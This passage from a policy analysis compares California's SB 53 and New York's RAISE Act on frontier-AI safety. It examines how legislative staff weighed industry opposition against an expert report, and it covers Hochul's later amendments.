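| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days, and members of the public can report too |
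| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protects employees responsible for safety, but not contractors |

SB 53 is also close to what Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 in July 2024. Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, whistleblower rules that left out contractors, and published safety plans whose content companies would choose. SB 53 included all three, but not the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had then called the core of its proposal.

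In August 2024 Anthropic warned Newsom that disclosure alone might let companies announce "very weak" safety practices and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by fining large developers that don't follow their own plans, but a company with a weak plan can still comply by following it. Anthropic still supported SB 53 and praised it for avoiding the technical mandates that had "plagued" the earlier bill.

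### How staff handled the opposition in 2025

The Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on 11 September 2025, six days after it was last amended. Staff warned members that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Time was about as short as in 2024, but the staff analysis was more restrained. Staff did not try to "set the record straight", and near the start of the analysis they listed 13 ways Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

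Amendments to the bill included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing the audits planned for 2030. Staff pointed out that the audits had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation, so members could see that this concession to opponents had taken the bill further from the advice it was meant to implement. Staff analyzing SB 1047 had no such outside standard to compare that bill with.

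Staff also compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had already passed. They noted that the New York bill allowed 72 hours for incident reports and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Members had this comparison before anyone testified, whereas at the 2024 hearing CalChamber's witness lacked time to compare SB 1047 with European law.

Staff also treated risk more carefully, separating harms that had already happened, such as deepfakes and privacy violations, from "less-established" ones that scientists still debated. They quoted the International AI Safety Report on the resulting dilemma for governments, which can act too early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence and act too late.

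But staff didn't apply the experts' test, which they had quoted, to their own sources. To illustrate the biological risk, they described the same classroom exercise that Gandhi had apparently relied on, which had no comparison group and so didn't meet the test. Later in the analysis they wrote, without citing a source, that a model can guide someone through making an unknown pathogen and a search engine can't.

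#### Both sides quote the experts

CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet would drop their opposition if Wiener made further changes. In a joint letter milder than anything they had sent about SB 1047, they asked him to bring the bill closer to the experts' report. A consultant could check each of these appeals by comparing the passage they quoted with the bill.

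Their strongest point concerned the revenue threshold. The experts did caution against rules based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with influential models. Staff had listed the increase in the threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the concessions to opponents. Wiener had met one objection with that change but strengthened the objection to size-based rules.

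The groups overstated the gap, however. They wrote that the bill covered powerful models "only if" a company with that much revenue had developed them. In fact smaller developers above 10^26 FLOP still had to report incidents, publish basic information about their models and respect the whistleblower rules. DeepSeek is also a poor example of what the revenue threshold missed. By the company's own figures, its V3 model used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to

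6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the computing threshold, so the bill wouldn't have covered V3 however much money DeepSeek made.

The groups made another appeal to the experts that the passage they quoted doesn't support. They objected to requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models the developers used internally, and said the experts warned "against this level of disclosure". The quoted passage is about disclosing specific vulnerabilities before anyone has fixed them. The summaries would be confidential and exempt from public records requests, and elsewhere in the report the experts called oversight of internal testing critical.

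The groups had told Wiener to follow the experts' report, but on whistleblowers they wanted the bill to stay with existing law, which mostly protects people who report illegal acts. The experts had suggested that lawmakers consider going further, because a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

Although the expert report had made the opposition's claims much easier to check, staff reprinted more than two pages of this letter without answering any of it directly. A member could have found most of the answers by looking earlier in the same document, in the bill summary and the passages from the report.

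### New York's governor as the last editor

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before this hearing. As Transformer explains, the governor of New York can in effect negotiate changes to a bill after both houses pass it. Hochul could therefore ask for a weaker law, whereas Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as written. This gave lobbyists in New York something to gain even if Hochul was unlikely to veto the bill.

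Insiders told Transformer in October 2025 that a veto had become unlikely after Newsom signed SB 53, but that industry pressure might weaken the bill. The Chamber of Progress wrote to Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and "any demonstrated urgency". Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, said he hadn't seen such intense lobbying since technology companies fought his bill on children and social media two years earlier. Supporters had a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the legislation. This shows that the idea was popular, but it doesn't show whether respondents had considered the bill's specific provisions.

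The version that passed was stricter than SB 53. It required safety plans to describe protections that would, if they worked, "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", whereas California let developers decide what to promise. It also covered companies based on their training spending, so it could apply to a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. Its strongest provision banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

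Hochul's changes removed that ban, cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million and mostly moved the text towards California's. They suggest that she gave more weight to the argument about a patchwork of state laws than to the forecasts of lost jobs, since a governor who believed a bill would destroy hundreds of thousands of jobs would have had good reason to veto it. SB 53 also gave her a model that another Democratic governor had already signed, which may have mattered as much as any briefing.

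When the American Innovators Network welcomed Governor Hochul's amendments to the RAISE Act, it said that it "ultimately" shared the bill's intent and didn't mention jobs. During its campaign that year, it had run advertisements warning that overregulation "could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". The network may have thought the amendments removed that danger, or the forecast may have been a campaign line it no longer needed. Legislative staff could have found out by asking the network which amendment had removed the threat to jobs.
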